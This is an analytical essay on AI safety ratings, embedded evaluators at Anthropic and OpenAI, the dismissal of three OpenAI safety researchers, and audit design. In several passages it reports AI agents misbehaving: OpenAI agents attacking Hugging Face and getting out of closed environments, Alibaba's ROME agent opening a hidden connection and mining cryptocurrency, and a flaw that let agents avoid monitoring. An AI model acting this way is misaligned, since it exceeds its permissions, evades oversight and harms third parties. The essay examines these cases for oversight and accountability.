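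Two of these grades differ between the institute's text and its tables. OpenAI has a C in the tables and a C+ in one sentence. The tables seem to use scores rounded down, so a company needs at least 2.3 for a C+. OpenAI missed that by 0.02, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic a B-, so the headline that no company did better than a C+ depends on rounding down.

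The other disagreement is about existential safety, the domain on preparing for AI systems that people might lose control of. According to the key findings, no company exceeds a C-, but the highest grade in every table is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received. The statement about C- is true, but it makes the best result sound better than it was.

Since December, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Some of this movement may come from the institute's changes to the index, which added Mistral, one new reviewer, and two indicators on safety incidents and military use. xAI also didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. But the reviewers had a serious new reason to mark xAI down, because its Grok chatbot had reportedly produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on a huge scale. The published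 grades don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

Incidents involving ChatGPT were already the main reason that scores for current harms fell considerably in the previous edition, according to the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

### What the 37 indicators reward

Outsiders can sort the indicators by what a company would have to do to score better on them. It might have to publish or sign something, change its practices, or have models that behave better and cause less harm.

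| Domain | Document or statement | Practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 15 | 5 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Safety research counts here as a practice, although the indicator tracks published papers, because somebody has to do the research before it can be published. A company's legal structure counts as a document because the indicator covers what the structure commits the company to, and a company can have a powerful safety committee that it never uses. Another reader might reclassify four or five indicators, but outcomes would still be a small minority.

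Disclosure affects the overall grades less than the number of indicators suggests. Ten of the 37 indicators belong to information sharing, but the institute gives each domain equal weight, so those ten together count for as much as the four on safety frameworks. The three leading companies did get their best grades in information sharing, but averaging the printed letter grades without that domain lowers Anthropic's average only from about 2.55 to 2.40 and leaves the top four in the same order.

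Two of the ten information-sharing indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether the company endorsed calls to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe, and the institute lists the statement making that call among its own projects. A company could reasonably refuse to sign and still have excellent safety processes.

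Four of the five outcome indicators are sets of standard tests designed by other organisations, and they produce a rather different ranking. Alibaba Cloud came first on Stanford's HELM Safety tests with 0.98 out of 1, and Z.ai came first on the AIR-Bench tests with 0.94. Anthropic scored 0.96 and 0.86 respectively. These results don't make the two Chinese companies' processes better than Anthropic's, because the tests mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and Z.ai publishes its model's weights, so a user can train the refusals away. The institute treats these tests as a minimum standard. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the index doesn't certify how safely any model performs in use, and recommends it more for comparing companies' governance than for choosing a product.

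Reviewers could also misread the test results. Google DeepMind's model has a 0.00 on the social bias test, one of five in HELM Safety. Its printed average of 0.87 is correct only if that test is left out, so the zero probably marks a missing result rather than a disastrous score.

Two of the five risk assessment practices didn't distinguish between the companies. No company reported commissioning an independent review of its safety evaluations, and none reported a human uplift trial for the model the institute examined. An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, but the institute examined the later Opus 4.7. Judging only the newest model is simple and fair across companies, but a company gets no credit for an expensive study of a very similar model a few months earlier.

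### OpenAI's lead and the July attack

The reviewers ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment for the breadth of its tests and its range of outside testers. Axios reported the results on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's lead in this domain was small. All three leading companies got a C+, so if the institute rounded down here too, less than 0.4 of a grade point separated them. Still, an outsider who used the domain to guess which of the nine companies would have the next serious accident would not have picked OpenAI.

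One accident is weak evidence about whether a rating works. Suppose that a top-rated company has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year if the rating is informative, and a 20% chance if it isn't. After one such incident, someone who was 50% confident that the rating is informative should drop to 33%, which is a noticeable change but far from a refutation. If agents had escaped from Mistral that week, the index would have looked accurate on equally thin evidence.

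Counting incidents across companies doesn't settle the question either. Three of the four highest-rated companies, including Anthropic and Meta, had this kind of accident. The likely explanation is that these companies have more capable models, test them harder for hacking and are more willing to report what went wrong.

The case is more useful for showing what the index didn't cover. The evidence on OpenAI's testing concerned GPT-5.5, while the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The indicator on dangerous-capability tests also covered only publicly released models, because companies disclose too little about internal use. OpenAI's agents had already started getting out of closed environments by the 3 June cutoff, but the reviewers could not have known this.

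The grade was imprecise because it combined several criteria. Reviewers' instructions described a C in risk assessment as partial assessments with uneven methods, little external input, and serious harms "mostly controlled". A reviewer would have to give a single letter to a company with plenty of outside testers but poor control of its agents.

The written comments were more informative. OpenAI said in the survey that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use began. This was good advice, although it concerned staff using a model, whereas the July attack came from a test. Meta did better on this point because its outside tests finished before broad internal use, but it got a D+ for the domain.

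The evidence sheets even included a similar accident. During a training run at Alibaba, an agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used some of the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught it before the research team noticed. The reviewers gave Alibaba credit for dealing with the problem properly. Asking the other eight companies how they would detect the same behaviour might have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

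The index has an indicator for internal monitoring and control, but it is in the existential-safety domain, where OpenAI got a D+. A reader worried about agents escaping would have needed that grade, not the one for risk assessment. OpenAI's overall grade of C would not have shown the difference between the two.

### Ratings by other groups

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. Its method pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection. For example, a framework would do well if it required the company's filters to block 95% of misuse attempts once a model solves half of a certain set of hacking problems. OpenAI's vague promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk would do badly. This method is a better test of a framework than its length, but a company could write an excellent framework and then ignore it.

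According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Those ratings and the institute's AI Safety Index aren't independent. For the safety-frameworks domain, the institute's reviewers did the grading, but they used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. If both rank Anthropic's framework above xAI's, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if the institute had developed its own indicators and gathered its own evidence.

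Two projects by Zach Stein-Perlman seem to have stopped. AI Lab Watch assessed how companies were working to prevent catastrophes, and AISafetyClaims examined what they said about the safety of their models. Both were last updated in September 2025, so neither covers Anthropic dropping its pause promise in February 2026 or any model released this year. An abandoned rating can stay online for years, and readers who don't check the date may think it is current.

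That September, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a comparison of what companies had reported under a voluntary G7 scheme. The comparison relies on the companies' own accounts, so, like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, it is better evidence of disclosure than of safety.

### Can outsiders trust the reviewers?

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell whether they agreed. A C+ could mean that everyone gave a C+, or that half gave an A- and half gave a D+. Suppose five reviewers graded a domain and their grades for one company had a standard deviation of 0.7. The average would have a standard error of

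0.7 / √5 ≈ 0.31

which is about the difference between a C and a C+. OpenAI's small lead in risk assessment could easily have come from the choice of reviewers. The overall scores are probably steadier because they average six domains, but the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud means nothing.

Confidentiality presumably lets reviewers grade harshly without worrying about their relations with the companies. The institute could still publish the number of reviewers and the spread of grades for each domain without naming anyone. It accepts that letting experts use their judgement on the weights can conflict with keeping the grading consistent.

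A second complaint is that companies lose marks for not disclosing information. The four companies that didn't answer the survey also rank in the bottom four. The institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work when companies control what they disclose. It says it chose indicators with enough evidence to tell companies apart, and it offers companies the survey as a chance to supply missing information.

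Marking companies down for silence is partly justified, because a company with good processes has good reason to describe them. It is less fair to Chinese companies, which are bound by national rules but make fewer voluntary commitments. To account for this, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain.

The index also treats silence inconsistently. If a company doesn't say whether customers can retrain its best model, the institute assumes they can't, which counts in the company's favour. On whistleblowing, some reviewers found nothing to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. When companies do provide information, the institute generally has to assume it is true.

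#### A rater that wants new laws

The institute wants new AI laws, so it benefits when every company gets a bad grade. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. In Cumming's press release for the December edition, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were less regulated than restaurants.

The reviewers have strong views too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the same release that he wanted proof that companies could cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. A D+ for existential safety is generous by that standard. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel co-signed the Not For Private Gain report on OpenAI, so the index and that report are not fully independent sources of criticism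 of the company.

The institute responds that it picked reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, left the grades to them, and published the evidence. That is a decent answer, although its own staff chose the indicators and collected the evidence. The institute's policy aims are probably a bigger problem for the level of the grades than for the ranking of the companies. Somebody who thinks Russell's standard is absurd can ignore the claim that the whole industry is failing and still learn that Anthropic discloses much more than Mistral. But the policy aims can affect the ranking too, because one indicator tracks companies' positions on AI safety laws.

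### Writing for the rating

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create reputational pressure, and news coverage provides some. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), an article on the index's December edition, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline as having earned some of the worst grades possible. A company that wants to avoid such headlines can improve its safety or, usually more cheaply, its paperwork.

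DeepSeek shows how far paperwork could go. It has no published framework and got an F for safety frameworks and a D- for information sharing. If it published enough to match OpenAI's grades in those two domains, its overall score would rise by roughly

((2.3 − 0) + (2.7 − 0.7)) / 6 ≈ 0.7

Writing a fairly good framework would lift DeepSeek's score from 0.47 to about 1.2, and its rank from eighth to fifth, even if it trained, tested and released models exactly as before. The reviewers might mark it down if its conduct didn't match the framework. But companies without a framework already got a little credit for signing a set of commitments that one reviewer dismissed as generic.

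The institute seems comfortable with companies aiming for a better grade. Its index web page lists ways each company could raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of this advice, such as telling xAI to build a substantial safety team, would be hard to follow without real change. Other advice is mainly to publish documents, such as a whistleblowing policy. Such a policy could help an employee who has seen something dangerous and doesn't know whom to tell, so writing documents for the rating isn't always a waste.

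California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a framework written to please a rater could also restrict the developer that wrote it. But the requirement gives developers a reason to promise less.

Because reviewers choose their own weights, a company can't calculate exactly how a new policy will affect its grade, and reviewers can discount a policy that looks empty. They discounted Meta's whistleblowing policy, which was reasonable on paper, because the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Letting reviewers choose the weights makes the grades somewhat harder to game, but also harder to check and somewhat less consistent.

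The Index could make its survey harder to game by changing a few questions each year without notice. Questions about a recent decision would work better than questions about another policy. For example, the survey could ask each company to name the last test result that delayed a release and say what engineers changed before the model came out. A company whose safety process had no effect on its releases would have to leave the answer blank or invent an incident that its staff knew had never happened.

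An auditor could check such an answer, which a rater working from public evidence mostly can't do. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will see unredacted documents and report on whether the company substantially complied with its duties under the law, including those concerning its own framework. The company can pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. These audits will test whether companies follow their frameworks, which no current rating can do, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

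## Embedded evaluators and the treatment of internal critics

Illinois won't require outside audits until 2028, but in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic pledged "employee-level access", according to Mowshowitz. On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes him promising "employee-like access" to internal systems.

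An employee can read old discussions, ask a colleague why a test stopped, and notice a problem nobody assigned them to look for. Outside evaluators have usually had much less freedom. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the model remotely, read its unedited reasoning, and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results.

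### What Anthropic has done

On 15 October Anthropic said it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

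METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR can then say what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

So far METR is the only evaluator with this access. Anthropic has a lower tier for narrow reviews, where evaluators such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio still need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier get more information than those in the lower tier and can publish without permission.

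Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, and Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of them.

Six evaluators can't read everything, but a random sample may be enough. If staff had mishandled 5% of a company's incidents, a random sample of 60 would include at least one mishandled incident about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). This works only if the company hands over the full list of incidents and lets the evaluators draw the sample, so who controls the scope may matter more than the number of evaluators.

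### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for studying models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

| | Question | Extent | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | six people for four months, on four agreed claims | selected models, code, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI selects | two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
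| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | that run only; a study of monitors is still under discussion | saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and of the monitoring | findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour? | six weeks from early December | a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | its own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
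| Goodfire | What is going wrong inside models during training? | monitoring and debugging of training runs | "deep access" to internal models and systems | some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

All of this falls short of what Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so OpenAI can't easily hide that it withheld something.

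Apollo has a similar protection. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because much of what would embarrass a developer of models that can hack also involves security.

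The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. If Transluce found the same kind of fault in another internal-only model this winter, it couldn't tell the public.

It could tell the Safety and Security Committee, though, which will receive its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also complain to the committee directly about access or redactions. This may be the best clause in any of the four agreements for reducing risk, because a part-time committee that otherwise seems to depend on managers for its information will hear from people who don't work for those managers. Outsiders still won't know whether the committee acted on what it heard.

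Transluce is taking no payment beyond computing and facilities. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI after it considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire could still prevent more harm than the other three if it finds faults during training and OpenAI's researchers fix them. But it won't give outsiders much independent evidence, because it mostly reports to the people whose work outsiders want checked.

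#### Talking to staff

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

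Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a case for this rule, because employees can be wrong or speak carelessly. If a tester says that nobody answers the monitoring alerts at weekends, Apollo can check the logs. But if she says that her team considers a required test useless, there may be no record to check, and OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined, but not what the team thought.

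### Does anyone check OpenAI's promises?

Mowshowitz complains that none of the four assessments involves checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary job. Going by the agreements' descriptions of the assessments, he is right. The assessors will study models, tests and monitoring records, but nobody is assigned to check whether staff paused work within 30 minutes of a severe alert, or whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed every release it should have.

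OpenAI had suggested something close to this itself. On 22 September it published its priorities for outside assessment, which included whether teams had followed the conditions of their safety cases (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Eight weeks later, this was no longer one of the assessors' main questions. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

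The lack of compliance checks in OpenAI's first phase should make outsiders a little suspicious, because checking a promise is often easier than studying a model. An assessor needs a list of severe alerts, the times at which staff paused the work and a few conversations, whereas finding out whether a model is secretly working against its developers is an unsolved research problem. OpenAI could fairly say that it chose organisations that are good at studying models and that a different kind of auditor should check its compliance, but a company that wanted an easy first phase could have started with its promises.

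OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, including information on how test results affect release decisions. That information would help show whether the tests contribute anything to safety, but the two organizations haven't settled the details.

### OpenAI's reasons for starting small

OpenAI says that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. A careless evaluator with an employee's access could also do a lot of damage.

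Limited access can also produce useful findings. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its monitoring system, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The two researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff on site and used company-issued devices that never left the building. They still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring.

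METR's work at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year is another example. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small, not very robust "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without permission. This finding was a much better guide to the events of July than a C+ grade for risk assessment. METR thanked the four companies for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than evaluators had previously had.

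OpenAI's terms seem to be improving. After the summer pilot, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. In November, Apollo and Transluce secured the right to say how redactions affected their conclusions. This is some evidence that OpenAI's phased approach is a real plan and not just an excuse.

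OpenAI said it had patched the flaws found in the summer pilot that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the patches. The new agreements may not fix this weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise couldn't properly test whether GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked after OpenAI said it had fixed a problem (Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026)). An assessor who finds a flaw should be able to test the repair, because outsiders otherwise have only the company's word that it works.

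OpenAI's position is harder to defend because Anthropic gave METR far broader access a month earlier, without waiting for a standard. In September, Altman also promised something stronger than phased access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the article's description. OpenAI could answer most of this criticism by publishing a date for full access and the conditions it wants to meet first.

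### Three dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI fired the AI safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators.

OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A research executive told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company does not fire people for raising concerns (The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*).

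The researchers published a letter on X the next day. Reporter.gr, citing CNBC, says they had addressed it to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, while KJZZ describes the recipients as the company's safety leadership. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, let its safety researchers talk openly with outside ones, and stop developing models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations, or at least with the principle of keeping models monitorable.

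OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the letter as saying that their contact with outsiders took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". The researchers also denied being the source of a news story about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor.

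Outsiders can't settle this from public information. All three had called for slower AI development or warned about its risks in September, but so had Altman, which makes it less likely that OpenAI fired them simply for those views. It seems more plausible that the company objected to how much they told outside evaluators. Whether that was a breach or part of their job depends on what they shared and what the rules allowed at the time. Even a serious company would have to act if staff leaked its secrets, but a company with an empty safety process would have an obvious motive to call inconvenient cooperation a leak.

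The board is well placed to find out. The researchers say some board members knew about their outside contacts, so the Safety and Security Committee could compare the written rules with what the three did, and with how OpenAI treated people who broke the same rules for other reasons. It could then publish its conclusion without revealing the information at issue.

But the dismissals can affect what staff tell outsiders, regardless of who is right about the cause. An employee who talks to Apollo this winter will know that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outside evaluators. If she isn't sure which rule they broke, her safest course is to say very little. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving staff a written list of what they may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within it.

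#### Their view of the November terms

The three researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He thinks embedded auditing fails if auditors are brought in for a specific job instead of being given an employee's access. According to Mowshowitz, all three argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

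Balesni also said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer, he said. If he is right, OpenAI was offering much less than employee-like access within about three weeks of promising it.

His account is also evidence against one of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI had apparently narrowed its offer before it fired the researchers, and METR, the group Balesni was most worried about, is one of the four assessors.

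### What insiders know and who speaks

Insiders can supply the evidence that outsiders lack for the confidence and consensus tests. Someone at OpenAI could have said in June that the monitors weren't running on hacking tests, a fact that no system card or rating showed. Balesni's story about his colleagues is a small piece of evidence for the consensus test, because it suggests that even staff close to the evaluators couldn't explain the company's policy.

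Outsiders hear from an unrepresentative group of insiders. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 safety staff think its testing is badly broken and the other 80 think it is fine. If 30% of the critics speak publicly but only 5% of the others do, outsiders hear from six critics and four defenders. They would conclude that most of the staff are alarmed, although only a fifth are. An assessor who can interview only ten people chosen by the company could meet no critics at all and make the opposite mistake.

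Testimony from insiders is therefore better evidence of specific facts than of how common an opinion is. If a former employee says that a certain monitor was off in a certain week, outsiders can ask the company for the logs and see whether it produces them. If she says that the culture has deteriorated, she may be right, but she may also be describing her own team or a quarrel with her manager. Jan Leike made this kind of broad complaint when he resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers*). He also said that his team had struggled for months to get crucial research done, which is easier to check.

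The three fired researchers say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. If so, worry about AI extends beyond a few people who left on bad terms. But someone could sign and still think OpenAI's own safety process is the best in the industry.

#### When silence means something

An absence of complaints is good evidence of good safety work only if staff can complain safely. OpenAI's exit documents once included a provision on cancelling departing employees' equity. Altman said in 2024 that it should never have been there and that he hadn't known about it. A former employee who thinks criticism could cost her a large part of her savings may stay silent whether the company's safety work is good or bad, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from her silence.

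The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter with four demands (Windows Central, *13 former and current OpenAI employees*). They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who disclose information about risks after other channels have failed.

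Outsiders can partly check whether a company does these things. They can read its standard exit agreement if it publishes one, and an assessor can send a test report through the anonymous channel and see who replies. A policy against retaliation is weaker evidence, because almost any company will adopt one. A company would be more convincing if it could point to an employee who embarrassed it over a safety problem and still works there, especially if that employee has since been promoted.

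### Audits that correct the paperwork

Embedded assessments are voluntary, and OpenAI can change their terms or end them. Legally required audits should last longer, but they could easily end up examining documents instead of dangers. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, whose theory of how writing plans can replace reducing risk came up in connection with the Nimrod, have also studied safety audits. Their *Audit masquerade* (2024) found that the corrective actions from audits mostly dealt with paperwork and seldom with the hazards themselves.

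An auditor with a deadline will tend to report a missing signature rather than a badly designed safeguard, because the signature is easier to find, harder to dispute and cheaper to correct. The company will be glad to fix it, and both can then show that the audit found problems and the company solved them. The study looked at what auditors asked for and didn't measure injuries, and occasionally a missing record does reveal a missing inspection. Still, this tendency is a good reason to read an auditor's findings rather than just count them.

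The audits under Illinois's SB 315 could have this problem. They would fill a gap by checking compliance, which OpenAI's four assessors aren't doing. But a company can prove much of its compliance with documents. It also pays its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has some reason to prefer findings that are easy to fix.

OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, in which it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (ITPro). If assessments like these satisfy the accord, a company can meet its commitment while negotiating which questions the assessor asks. Because the accord is voluntary, nobody can force the company to accept harder questions.

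Auditors could avoid much of the paperwork problem by starting from events rather than documents. To check OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, an auditor could pick 50 severe alerts at random, find out how long each affected job kept running, and ask the people on duty what happened in the slowest cases. If staff had ignored the rule, the auditor would likely notice. Confirming that the rule exists, that staff have read it and that someone reviews it every year probably would not reveal this.

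Audit reports could also separate corrective actions that only change a document from those that change a model, a safeguard or someone's authority. If 45 of 50 actions only changed documents, readers should be cautious about counting them as safety improvements. Auditors should return to test the most important fixes themselves, and they should choose whom to interview.

It would also help if auditors reported how deeply they had looked. AVERI, an auditing organisation that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in a framework with 47 co-authors (MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026)). A standard scale would make it harder for a company to present a quick review of its documents as a long inspection of its systems.

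Illinois could also ask its auditors to name safety documents that a developer could drop. The Australian contractor that had nine audits in 20 days shows what can happen when outside checks only add requirements. Engineers who prepare files for Apollo, METR, Transluce, Illinois and the White House will have less time to fix the problems those reviewers find.
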